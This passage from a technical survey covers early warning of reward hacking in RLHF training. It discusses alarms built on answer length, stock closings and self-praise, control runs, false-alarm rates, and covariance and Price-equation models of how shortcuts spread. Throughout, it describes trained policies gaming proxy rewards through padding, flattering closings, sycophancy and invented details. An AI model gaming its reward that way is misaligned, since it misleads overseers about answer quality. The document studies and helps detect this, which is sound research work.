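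A larger bonus also makes the onset date earlier, sometimes even when the behavior spreads no faster. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with α at 0.3 and 1.0. In the run with the "feel free" closing, the onset moved from step 133 at the smallest bonus to 91 and then 70 at the largest. Prevalence reached 20% at steps 139, 93 and 80, so the policy did learn the shortcut sooner with a larger bonus. In the VerInstruct format run, the onset moved from step 316 to 301 to 262, but prevalence reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312. A likely cause of the earlier onset in this run is the gap threshold, because a gap of 0.10 requires a third of outputs to earn the bonus when α is 0.3 but only a tenth when α is 1.0.

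Wang and colleagues did two human checks, both with the paper's own authors as readers. Five of them, who didn't know the training step, labeled the shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 responses from four runs. All five agreed on 85 responses, and at least three agreed on each of the rest. This is good evidence that people can recognize the shortcuts consistently, but not that quality fell at the reference onset. Two authors also graded answers from 24 training steps with the clean judge's rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. Such errors cancel out of G(t), which is the clean reward plus the bonus, minus the clean reward, but they could easily blur the peak of the clean reward. Wang and colleagues caution against treating the onsets as absolute human ground truth.

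### Classifying the change between two checkpoints

Another way to date the divergence is to look only at the direction in which scores move. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, compares neighboring checkpoints and classifies each transition by whether the proxy reward and an AI judge's score rose or fell:

| Proxy reward | Judge's score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment |
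| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls | Falls | Optimization collapse |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation |

If only one of the two changes, the transition is "mixed or ambiguous". A separate label, "evaluator gaming", marks any transition in which another judge's score moves in the opposite direction from the main judge's. Such a transition may not involve gaming, since two judges can simply disagree.

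The scheme distinguishes failures that look the same on a gold curve. If quality and proxy reward drop together, the training itself has probably gone wrong, and a better reward model may not help. If quality drops while proxy reward rises, the proxy is more likely the cause.

One can apply the scheme to a checkpoint's average scores or to each prompt separately. In one of Abahana's examples, a user asked about tax software. At step 1,000 the policy mentioned H&R Block and TurboTax, but at step 1,200 it described "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which it had apparently made up. The proxy reward rose slightly, while the two judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4. An average can hide such a case. If eight answers improve by one point and two get worse by three, the average still rises by 0.2.

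Abahana found hidden failures of this kind in 3 of 12 training settings, where individual prompts showed a reward-hacking transition but the averages did not. This is weak evidence about how often such failures happen. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 50%, and one of the three settings had only one case among 128 prompt-level transitions. The other two had 19 and 12 cases. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the study covered 64 prompts, 31 checkpoint transitions and 1,920 prompt-level transitions. Each judge scored each answer once, and no run was repeated with a different seed, so some of the prompt-level failures may be grading noise.

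The first drop in an average score may well be noise, so a developer who uses it to date the divergence may get the date wrong. Going by average scores, four of the 31 checkpoint transitions counted as reward hacking, but none did once Abahana ignored changes of up to 0.1. The prompt-level count fell only from 127 to 105, probably because a judge who changes a single answer's score usually changes it by at least a point. The two judges' average scores also moved in opposite directions in 14 of the 31 transitions, so whether quality seemed to be rising or falling depended on the judge.

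Averaging can weaken the warning from a surface feature in the same way. If the health assistant doubles the length of a tenth of its answers, average length rises by only about 10%, although the change would be obvious to anyone comparing answers to the same prompts. Tracking the share of prompts whose answers change greatly in length would make the change easier to see.

### Scoring an alarm

Once each run has a date, two rates describe an alarm's performance alongside its lead time:

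- *Detection rate* is the share of runs with a decline in which the alarm sounds before the event.
- *False-alarm rate* is the share of control runs in which the alarm sounds at all.

Lead time on its own can mislead because it can be measured only in runs where the alarm went off. An alarm that goes off in only the two easiest runs out of twenty can still have a long average lead time. The controls also need to last as long as the other runs, because an alarm that checks every checkpoint has more chances to go off in a longer run.

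Developers can usually trade false alarms against late or missed warnings by moving the threshold. A length alarm set at 1.2 times the starting value will sound earlier than one set at 2 times, but also in more healthy runs. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve. Comparing two features by their whole curves is fairer than comparing them at one threshold each, because one threshold may be looser than the other.

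Ecologists trying to predict the collapse of animal populations have seen how steep this trade-off can be. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, an alarm set at one standard deviation provided up to 16 days' notice, but with more than 50% false positives. Raising the threshold to two standard deviations cut false positives to about 10%, and the alarm still detected up to 65% of the real cases.

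Waiting for confirmation is another way to avoid false alarms, but it shortens the lead time. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shared computing cluster with 200 training jobs, using artificial quality curves instead of real models. Its rule stops a job after k consecutive drops in evaluation score. About 96 jobs were due to decline. With k = 1 the rule stopped 127 jobs, so dozens of the alarms were false. With k = 2 it stopped 93, almost all of them correctly, and with k = 3 only 57. With k = 4 it stopped two, because quality peaked more than halfway through training and few jobs had four evaluations left. The rule uses the quality score itself and acts only after the peak, so it isn't an early warning, but an alarm based on a surface feature involves the same trade-off.

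### Why control runs are indispensable

Selecting runs that went bad and looking for features that changed beforehand can produce false warning signs. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed this in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so nothing was pushing them toward collapse, but some collapsed by chance. They selected 266 of these and found that two standard warning signs, rising variance and rising similarity between successive measurements, appeared more often just before the collapses than in the simulations as a whole. A population that collapses by chance has to get there through an unusual string of losses, which looks like a trend.

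The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the chance of seeing the evidence if a suspect is innocent with the chance that the suspect is innocent given the evidence. The corresponding mistake for an alarm is to confuse the share of declines that follow a warning with the share of warnings that precede a decline. Surface features make this mistake easy because they drift in healthy runs too. If six independent features each change noticeably in half of all runs, about 98% of runs will have at least one change that could later be called a warning. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings observe that earlier studies had largely overlooked false positives because they tested warning signs mainly on systems known to be approaching a collapse.

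Zhang and colleagues' simulation shows that a useless alarm can look good without controls. They tested a rule that stops every reinforcement-learning job at a fixed point in training, whatever its scores. It caught 100% of the jobs that were going to decline. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, roughly matched the share of jobs that declined (57% when 60% declined and 20% when 20% did) because the rule does not distinguish bad runs from good ones. The rule based on two consecutive drops still had a precision of 89% when only 20% of the jobs declined.

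An alarm can also look more accurate than it is if the controls include runs in which it could not plausibly have gone off. The fixed-point rule stops every healthy reinforcement-learning job, yet its false-positive rate was 64.5%. This may be because the healthy jobs in the calculation include other kinds of fine-tuning, which the rule leaves alone. With more of these other jobs in the mix, the false-positive rate was only 9.7%, although the rule still stopped every reinforcement-learning job.

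The best controls are probably repeated runs of one recipe in which some seeds overoptimize and others don't, because the runs differ only by chance. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* reports the share of seeds that hack, with each run trained long enough for hacking to develop fully if it is going to. A run that stops early may look healthy only because hacking has not yet developed. A run with some protection against overoptimization may still decline, so it isn't automatically a control. When Yang and colleagues randomly dropped about half of the rubric's criteria at each step, gold reward on their science questions still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

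The two CHERRL runs in which no exploitation appeared could serve as controls, as could the two runs without a bonus, one for each task. But Wang and colleagues tested their detection tools only on the six runs with exploitation, so their results include no false-alarm rate.

### Two features compared

Suppose the company behind the health assistant tests two alarms on 40 past runs. Gold reward fell in 20 of these, and the other 20 are controls. One alarm tracks average answer length (feature A), and the other tracks the share of answers that end with the same closing line (feature B). The numbers are invented.

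| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings before the gold peak, in 20 runs with a decline | 18 | 16 |
| Warnings in 20 controls | 12 | 1 |
| Median lead time | 150 steps | 60 steps |
| Detection rate | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Precision in this test | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Precision if one run in ten goes bad | 0.14 | 0.64 |

A looks better than B on detection rate and lead time if the controls are left out. Including them shows that only 18 of A's 30 alarms are correct, compared with 16 of B's 17.

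Half of the runs in this test went bad, which is likely far more than in ordinary training. If p is the share of runs that go bad, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

With p = 0.1, 10 of every 100 runs would be bad. Feature A would trigger an alarm in 9 of those and in 54 of the 90 healthy runs, so only 9 of its 63 alarms would be correct. Feature B would trigger an alarm in 8 of the bad runs and in four or five healthy ones, so 8 of its 12 or 13 alarms would be correct. Feature A would therefore be the worse warning in this example, even though its alarms come earlier.

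How much worse A is depends on how the company responds to an alarm. If it stops the run, A would end more than half of all healthy runs. If it only runs an extra evaluation with a gold judge, A might still be acceptable, since 63 evaluations would find 9 of the 10 bad runs, compared with about 12 evaluations to find 8. But if doctors have to read the answers in every evaluation, about 51 more evaluations are too many for finding one more bad run.

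Twenty controls are also too few to estimate B's precision accurately. One false alarm in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%. If one run in ten goes bad, that rate would lower B's precision from 0.64 to 0.26. The difference between 12 false alarms and 1 is unlikely to be luck, so B almost certainly has the lower false-alarm rate, but the company would need many more healthy runs to know how far to trust it.

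## Why some features drift before others

A surface feature can change while gold reward is still rising because the proxy may favor the feature from the first step of training, but the harm from that change takes longer to outweigh the other improvements.

### Drift as a covariance

Suppose training only reweights responses that the original model could already give. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηR), where R is the response's proxy reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The optimization strength η (eta) starts at zero. If one response scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 2.7 times as large at η = 1 as it was at the start.

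*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the reweighted policy is the unique optimum when training maximizes the proxy reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the original model. Repeating a small reweighting at every step also produces the same series of policies, so we can treat η as a rough measure of training progress.

As η increases, the logarithm of a response's probability changes at the rate R − mean(R), where the mean is over the current policy's responses. Responses that score above the current average become more common, and the rest become rarer. For any feature f, such as the number of words, multiplying by f and averaging gives

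rate of change of mean(f) = mean of f × (R − mean(R)) = Cov(f, R).

This covariance is positive if responses with more of the feature tend to score higher. It depends on the current policy, so it changes during training.

If f is the proxy reward R, the rate is the variance of R, which can't be negative, so the proxy reward never falls. If f is gold reward, the rate is Cov(gold, R). Gold reward rises while this covariance is positive and peaks where it reaches zero. The covariance between answer length and R may be positive from the start, in which case length is already rising before gold reward peaks.

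Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a version for the total change in a feature:

change in mean(f) = Cov(f, exp(ηR)) / mean(exp(ηR)),

with both terms calculated under the original model. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for the gain in gold reward. Shapira and colleagues were interested in sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. In their experiments, the extra reward for agreeing answers predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

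### Poor, good and padded answers

Suppose the original health assistant gives three kinds of answer. Half are poor, with a gold and proxy reward of 0. Another 45% are good, with a gold and proxy reward of 1. The remaining 5% are padded, with a gold reward of 0.2 but a proxy reward of 2. These invented numbers lead to the following run:

| η | Poor | Good | Padded | Mean gold | Mean proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
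| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 24% | 58% | 18% | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 14% | 57% | 29% | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 8% | 51% | 42% | 0.59 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 2% | 30% | 68% | 0.44 | 1.66 |

The share of padded answers more than triples by η = 1, while gold reward is still rising. Gold reward peaks at about η = 1.34, when a quarter of the answers are padded. An alarm set to go off when this share doubles from its starting value would do so at about η = 0.51, well before the peak.

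Padding does little harm at first because padded answers mostly replace poor ones, which are even worse. As poor answers run out, padded answers increasingly replace good ones. When average answer quality peaks, a fifth of the growth in padded answers comes from replacing good ones, and this loss exactly cancels the gain from replacing poor ones.

Cov(gold, R) is 0.22 at the start, 0.07 at η = 1 and zero at the peak. A developer with gold scores for one checkpoint's answers could estimate this covariance without comparing neighboring checkpoints. A value approaching zero would suggest that the peak is near.

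Average length is a less reliable signal than the padded share. Suppose poor answers have 100 words, good ones 200 and padded ones 400. Average length then rises from 160 words at the start to 233 when gold reward peaks. In a control run where the proxy gives padded answers their correct score of 0.2, gold reward rises throughout and the padded share shrinks. Average length still grows to 197 words by η = 3, because good answers are longer than poor ones. An alarm at 1.2 times the starting length would go off in both runs. An alarm at 1.3 times would go off only in the overoptimized run, at about η = 0.94, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which threshold was right.

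### Rare features and changes of direction

Some features are either present or absent, such as a closing line. If p is the share of responses with the feature, its covariance with R simplifies to

p(1 − p) × (mean R with the feature − mean R without it).

A rare feature spreads slowly at first, even if the proxy rewards it strongly, while one that is already fairly common can grow much faster. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this rich-get-richer dynamic with a toy model.

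When a shortcut starts out rare, an alarm set at a fixed share of answers can go off too late. Suppose only 0.01% of the original assistant's answers are padded and 49.99% are good. Gold reward now peaks at about η = 4.4, when the padded share is still 1.5%. The share reaches 10% at about η = 6.3, by which time gold reward has fallen from 0.98 to 0.92. An alarm at 10% therefore comes after the peak, though it would have given plenty of notice in the first version of the example. A developer could instead set the alarm at ten times the starting share, but that is one answer in a thousand, so someone who reads a few hundred answers per checkpoint would probably see no padded ones.

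The direction of drift can also change, so a feature that seems to be disappearing early in training may return. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few responses with extremely high rewards can dominate once optimization is strong. Suppose half of the assistant's answers contain a list. Most of these score 0, but 2% score 4, and every answer without a list scores 0.5. Answers with lists score lower on average, so their share falls at first, from 50% to 47%. It returns to 50% by about η = 0.8 and reaches 81% at η = 1.5, because the few high-scoring answers with lists become much more common.

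### Where real training departs from the model

In the model, training reweights every possible response, however rare, but real training can only reward the responses it samples. A pattern that occurs once in 10,000 responses has a 0.16% chance of appearing in a group of 16. Its high reward has no direct effect until it appears, and when that happens depends partly on chance.

The same problem limits attempts to calculate drift in advance. Aouad and colleagues applied exponential reweighting to pools of 8,192 existing responses per prompt, and gold reward improved with more comparison data in the same way as under best-of-n sampling. A developer could use such a pool to estimate which features will grow. But a pool of that size has a 44% chance of containing no examples of a pattern that occurs in one in 10,000 responses.

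Shared parameters are another departure and can make drift faster. An update that makes one padded answer about headaches more likely may also encourage padding in answers about allergies, including answers that training has never sampled. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, an online post about toy models of training, a reader suggests that training may favor patterns that are useful in many settings if an update in one setting carries over to others. The reader adds that some patterns may win out because they improve more quickly, even if they receive little reward at first.

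The training recipe also affects drift. *SimHack* found that policies with a higher initial rate of hacking don't always reach the onset sooner. Changing the order of the training problems, the number of sampled responses or the learning rate could markedly shift the onset, even from the same starting policy. Some length growth comes from the loss function instead of the reward, so Cov(length, R) wouldn't capture it.

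The model is therefore more useful for explaining the direction and rough order of changes than for predicting their dates.

### Measuring selection between checkpoints

An exact version of the covariance formula holds for real training as well, because it makes no assumption about how the probabilities changed. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it and found that it was the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. Let w be a response's probability under the next checkpoint divided by its probability under the current one. Then

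change in mean(f) = Cov(w, f) + mean of (w × change in f).

The first term, *selection*, measures how far training has shifted probability toward responses with the feature. The second, *transmission*, measures how much the feature's value has changed for the same response. Transmission is zero for surface features, since a 300-word answer has 300 words whichever checkpoint wrote it. It can be nonzero for features of the model's internal activity, because a new checkpoint may process the same text differently.

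In the table above, padded answers become 3.5 times as common between η = 0 and η = 1, so w is 3.5 for each padded answer. It is 1.3 for good answers and 0.48 for poor ones. The covariance of w with padding is 0.13, which matches the increase in padded answers from 5% to 18%.

Soubki and colleagues use the term *trait hitchhiking* for cases where training changes a feature that the reward doesn't target. They demonstrated it by training a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In a separate test, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion after one of three runs in which 50% of the training suggestions were right, and after two of three runs at both 75% and 90%. The effect stayed near zero at 10% and 25%, and in runs without suggestions.

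The reward in this experiment had no bonus for agreement, but agreeing with the suggestion often led to a correct answer. Chance also mattered a lot, since runs with the same recipe and equally accurate suggestions ended very differently.

In another test, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model while it learned to solve school mathematics problems. At the start, five features correlated positively with reward, five negatively and five hardly at all. Over 20 training steps, the positively correlated features generally rose and the negatively correlated ones generally fell. These changes leveled off around steps 3 to 5, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving. An alarm triggered by changes in these features would have gone off almost immediately, even though the run was going well.

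The estimated changes had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones, which shows that a limited number of samples is enough for a good estimate. It is a weak test of a theory, because the Price equation is true by definition. The initial correlations are more informative for early warning, because they indicated the direction of later drift and a developer can measure them before any drift occurs. Calculating w requires the next checkpoint, so the equation explains a change only after it has happened. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe it as accounting and not as a way to forecast a run.

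*Trait selection decomposition*, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, has a similar aim. Van der Weij, Schindler and co-authors from organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced it in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) and verified it empirically across reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. Explanations of why a trait spreads are mostly qualitative, and the researchers want measurements that let people compare and test those explanations. They are mainly concerned with misaligned traits, because a developer who knows which pressure is causing such a trait to spread can try to remove that pressure.

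Separating the pressures on surface features could help tell harmless drift from harmful drift. In the simplified model, the pressures can be separated whenever the proxy is a sum of two scores, because a feature's covariance with the sum is the sum of its covariances with each score.

### Which planted shortcuts spread early

CHERRL's proxy reward is such a sum, the clean reward plus α times the bonus b for a planted shortcut, so

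Cov(shortcut, proxy) = Cov(shortcut, clean reward) + α × Cov(shortcut, b).

The bonus pushes the shortcut's frequency up in every run. The clean reward also pushes it up if good answers tend to contain the shortcut, and pushes it down if they tend not to.

Wang and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 steps, before exploitation had begun in any run. They counted an answer as successful if its clean reward was above 0.5, and calculated an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a successful answer contains the shortcut divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain it, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the shortcut is less common among successful answers.

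The ratios ranged from 0.53 to 1.09, and higher ratios mostly coincided with earlier exploitation. On HealthBench, exploitation began at step 68 for the reassuring tone (ratio 1.02), step 91 for the stock closing (0.91) and step 460 for self-praise (0.57). On VerInstruct, it began at step 116 for the planted words (1.09), step 301 for the rigid format (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). Wang and colleagues suggest that when a shortcut and good answers occur together, training reinforces both, so the policy learns the shortcut sooner.

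The order is perfect within each task, which would happen by chance in both tasks only one time in 36. But six runs are few, and they aren't independent, because the two slowest both involve self-praise. Self-praise may be slow for some reason unrelated to its odds ratio.

The other four ratios are fairly close to 1, and they aren't stable. Over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the ratio was 1.01 for the format run and 0.78 for the stock closing, which reverses their order. Wang and colleagues report that the relationship held at the other two bonus sizes, but comparing the two runs doesn't support this. At both α = 0.3 and α = 1.0, the format run had the higher ratio (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), yet its exploitation began almost 200 steps later. The difference in tasks may explain the reversal, but if so, the results at these two bonus sizes can't test the relationship, because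 each task had only one run at each size.

In the simplified model, the effect is also too small to explain how late self-praise appeared. The log odds of a shortcut grow at a rate equal to its reward advantage. Suppose half of the answers without self-praise succeed, and success is worth one point. With an odds ratio of 0.57, about 36% of the answers with self-praise succeed. They lose about 0.14 points on average, which reduces the 0.5 bonus to a net advantage of about 0.36. The reassuring tone has an advantage of about 0.5, so self-praise should take about 1.4 times as long to spread. Its onset on HealthBench came almost seven times as late.

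A shortcut's starting frequency could explain much more of the delay. At the same reward advantage, a shortcut takes five times as long to grow from 0.01% of answers to 20% as it does to grow from 5% to 20%. The odds ratio doesn't measure this, since a very rare shortcut and a common one can have the same ratio. Wang and colleagues cite rarity to explain why no exploitation appeared in two of their eight runs. Starting frequency may well be the main reason for the differences among the other six, with the association with good answers playing a smaller part.

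### Which shortcuts grow quickly once found

Wang and colleagues also found that in five of the six runs, the shortcut's prevalence increased by at least 40% over the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the format run.

To find out why, the researchers asked the original 4-billion-parameter model to produce each pattern on request. In 300 attempts per pattern, it succeeded 100% of the time with the planted words, 98.67% with the tone, 95% with self-praise and only 66% with the format. They conclude that the difficulty of generating a pattern limits its growth. This makes sense, since a policy receives no bonus when it gets the structure wrong. But the evidence is one slow run with one difficult pattern. The format could also have spread slowly because it often conflicted with what the user had asked for.

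A larger bonus didn't reliably speed up this growth. In the format run it made almost no difference. In the run with the stock closing, going from 20% to 60% prevalence took 29 steps with the smallest bonus, 18 with the middle one and 20 with the largest. The simplified model predicts that a larger bonus should speed up growth considerably, so something else must have limited it. In the format run, the limit may have been how hard the format was to generate. The training algorithm may also have limited growth, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If most of the variation within a group comes from the bonus, doubling the bonus roughly doubles the standard deviation, and the size of the update hardly changes.

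Slow growth should help early warning, because more steps pass between the first visible change and widespread exploitation. With a bonus of 0.5, the format reached 20% prevalence 130 steps before the reference onset, while the stock closing reached 20% two steps after its own onset. But the timing of the format's early rise hardly depended on the size of the bonus, so the rise may have had little to do with the bonus. If formatting also changes this way in a control run without a bonus, the signal that gave 130 steps of notice would also raise a false alarm in that run.

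### What to expect of early and late features

A feature should drift early if the proxy reward favors it, the original model already uses it fairly often, and it is easy to produce. Friendly closings, extra lists and longer answers all seem to meet these conditions. A feature that is also associated with good answers should drift even earlier, but it is a worse warning sign, because training toward better answers would make it more common even with a perfect proxy. The features that drift first are therefore likely to cause the most false alarms.

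Features should drift later if they are rare in the original model, hard to produce or uncommon in good answers. Self-praise is the clearest case in CHERRL. It is probably a more specific warning sign, since a healthy run is unlikely to increase it, but it may appear only after another shortcut has lowered quality. If the health assistant learns to pad its answers before it learns to praise them, padding may cause the gold peak well before an alarm on self-praise goes off.

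A feature that moves late in training can still give useful warning if it causes the decline. The amount of warning depends on how harmful each instance is. In the three-answer example, a padded answer has a gold reward of 0.2, and the alarm, set at twice the starting share of padded answers, goes off at η = 0.51, well before gold reward peaks at η = 1.34. If a padded answer had a gold reward of −1 instead, the padded share would grow as before, but gold reward would peak at about η = 0.56, soon after the alarm. Mild flaws that accumulate should therefore be easier to catch in time than severe ones.

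The model also suggests a way to choose features before a run begins. A developer could score a sample of the original model's answers with both the proxy and a gold judge, then look for features whose covariance is positive with the proxy but zero or negative with gold. In the example, the padded share qualifies because its covariance is 0.07 with the proxy and −0.01 with gold. Average length does not qualify, since longer answers score higher on both.

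## How length, formatting and repetition move in recorded runs

The covariance account predicts that features the proxy favors will drift early. Testing this requires real training runs in which only the policy changes between checkpoints.

### Measuring the same thing at every checkpoint

Training logs often record the average answer length at each step, but the prompts change from step to step. If one batch contains more questions about drug interactions than the last, the health assistant's answers get longer for a reason unrelated to drift. It is better to set aside a few hundred prompts and have every checkpoint answer them.

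The sampling settings also have to stay the same, and some settings hide drift. In *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length growth in this kind of training, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) had each model answer 500 held-out prompts per dataset. They limited answers to 256 tokens and used a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words. These settings are reasonable for comparing finished models, but in a monitor the penalty would make a repetitive policy look less repetitive than it is, and the limit would hide any growth in length past 256 tokens.

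Two checkpoints can have the same average answer length but very different spreads. If all answers have about 300 tokens at one checkpoint, and half have 200 and half have 400 at the next, the average hasn't moved but the standard deviation has gone from almost zero to 100. If there is a length limit, the average levels off and the spread shrinks as more answers reach it, even if the policy would write more without it. The share of answers cut off is then more informative than the average.

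Trajectories are worth plotting against both training steps and KL divergence. An alarm needs the plot against steps because lead times are measured in steps. The plot against KL makes it easier to compare runs that learn at different speeds, but it can double back on itself when KL falls. In Singhal and colleagues' runs, KL usually fell in the second half of training, as the KL penalty pulled the policy back toward its starting point. KL also grows with response length, because the log ratio for a response is a sum over its tokens. If responses double in length while the average divergence per token stays the same, KL doubles.

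A standard significance test is far too sensitive to serve as an alarm. Suppose each checkpoint writes 400 answers and length has a standard deviation of 90 tokens. The difference between two independent averages has a standard error of

√(90²/400 + 90²/400) ≈ 6.4 tokens,

and a difference of about twice that is significant at the usual 5% level. A rise of 13 tokens, about one short sentence, would pass the test. Reusing the same prompts makes the test even more sensitive. If the lengths of two checkpoints' answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 4.5 tokens and a 9-token rise is enough. The test establishes only that the policy has changed, which was the purpose of training it, and says nothing about quality.

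Drift in control runs is a better baseline. Suppose that by step 300, the assistant's responses in healthy control runs have grown by 60 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 40 tokens between runs. A 13-token rise would be smaller than usual, and an alarm set two standard deviations above the healthy average would go off only when length had risen by 140 tokens.

### How much of the reward comes from length

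Singhal and colleagues studied how much of the increase in proxy reward comes from longer outputs alone. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical questions with upvotes as the preferences, and RLCD contains dialogues with machine-generated preferences.

They sorted the answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each band. Little of the change within a band can be due to length. The average of these changes, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is what they call the *non-length reward gain*. The rest of the gain comes from answers moving into bands for longer answers.

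Suppose 80% of the health assistant's original answers are short, with an average proxy reward of 0, and 20% are long, with an average of 1. After training, 20% are short and average 0.1, while 80% are long and average 1.1. The overall average has risen by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9, but the average within each length group has risen by only 0.1. About 14% of the gain therefore comes from something other than the shift to longer answers.

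Singhal and colleagues' results were:

| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because few of the trained policy's answers were short enough to fall in the same length bands as the original ones. Tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and gave shares of 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's high share may partly reflect the length limit, since its answers were already fairly close to it. The method also can't distinguish padding from useful information, and a longer answer that contains more information deserves some of the extra reward.

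The researchers traced the growth mainly to the reward models. In the WebGPT data, people preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but when the reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, the scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward models had low confidence on most comparisons, and their few high-confidence predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Cov(length, R) was therefore strongly positive before training began, so the covariance account predicts the early growth in length.

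To see what length could achieve alone, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with the formula

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A WebGPT answer with 78 tokens scores 0.5, and one with 156 scores 1. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators preferred the resulting policies to the original model on 56% of WebGPT prompts, 59% of Stack prompts and 64% of RLCD prompts. The policies trained with real reward models did about as well, at 58%, 58% and 63%.

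These policies learned to do more than write longer answers. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but the annotators preferred them only 48% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy learned to write more descriptively. Without the penalty, the length-only policies won just 53% and 51% of comparisons on these two datasets.

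These runs mainly suggest that an alarm based on rising length could give false positives. On WebGPT, average length more than doubled while the simulated annotators came to prefer the policy's answers. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may favor long answers, so some of the improvement may not be real. The runs also generally lasted only 150 to 200 steps, which may be too short for a decline to appear.

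### Successful runs with shorter answers, and failed runs with every pattern

Length sometimes falls in a successful run. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) trained a Chinese chat assistant in two sizes. They balanced their preference data so that, among pairs with a similar difference in length, the longer response won as often as it lost. PPO then shortened the 6-billion-parameter model's answers from 255 to 237 tokens on average and lengthened the 32-billion-parameter model's from 306 to 380. On AlignBench, a set of Chinese questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten, the smaller model's score rose from 4.58 to 4.90 and the larger model's from 6.37 to 6.75. Human annotators also preferred the larger model's new answers on 30% of prompts and its old ones on 15%, with the rest tied. These lengths are from before and after PPO, so length may have moved differently in between.

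Singhal and colleagues saw something similar when they balanced the Stack preferences by length. Answers shrank from 203 to 148 tokens, and simulated annotators preferred them to the standard PPO policy's answers on 57% of prompts. Training on harmlessness alone didn't lengthen answers either, probably because refusals are short and usually harmless. The researchers noticed that the outputs eventually "started to look strange", and a length alarm may well have missed whatever was going wrong.

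Length changes varied unusually widely across the runs in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. In all its legal and financial runs, average answer length ended near the 5,000-token limit, and by the end 35% to 96% of answers were cut off at that limit, depending on the run. In one finance run, this share rose from 9% to 96%, and the final policy scored 0.38, while four policies trained with other graders scored 0.45 or 0.46. The cutoff may have lowered the score directly, since an answer that stops midway can't meet criteria about its conclusion.

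In one run on the medical questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy collapsed, and its average answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. Its final score on the harder questions was 0.03, compared with 0.08 for the original model. The grader agreed with stronger AI judges on only about half of the rubric criteria, so its rewards were little better than noise. A poor grader doesn't always cause a collapse, though, since an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the same one improved from 0.16 to 0.21.

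With a different grader, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score on the same questions fell from 0.16 to 0.08, while its answers grew slowly or hardly at all. A length alarm therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, and it could still miss a failure like this. The study included no dedicated test for reward hacking, so some of these failures may be ordinary training failures rather than overoptimization.

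### When the training loss lengthens answers

Answers can also get longer when the reward doesn't favor length. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four competition problems that it consistently failed to solve. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, so Cov(length, R) was zero. The answers still grew longer as the training loss fell, which the covariance account doesn't explain.

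Fatemi and colleagues' explanation involves the way PPO spreads the final reward over the tokens of an answer. A setting called λ, often 0.95, makes the reward's influence fade by 5% with each token back from the end. In a long answer these weights add up to about 1/(1 − λ), or 20, however many tokens there are. PPO then averages over all T tokens, so the average loss is roughly proportional to

−R / (T(1 − λ)),

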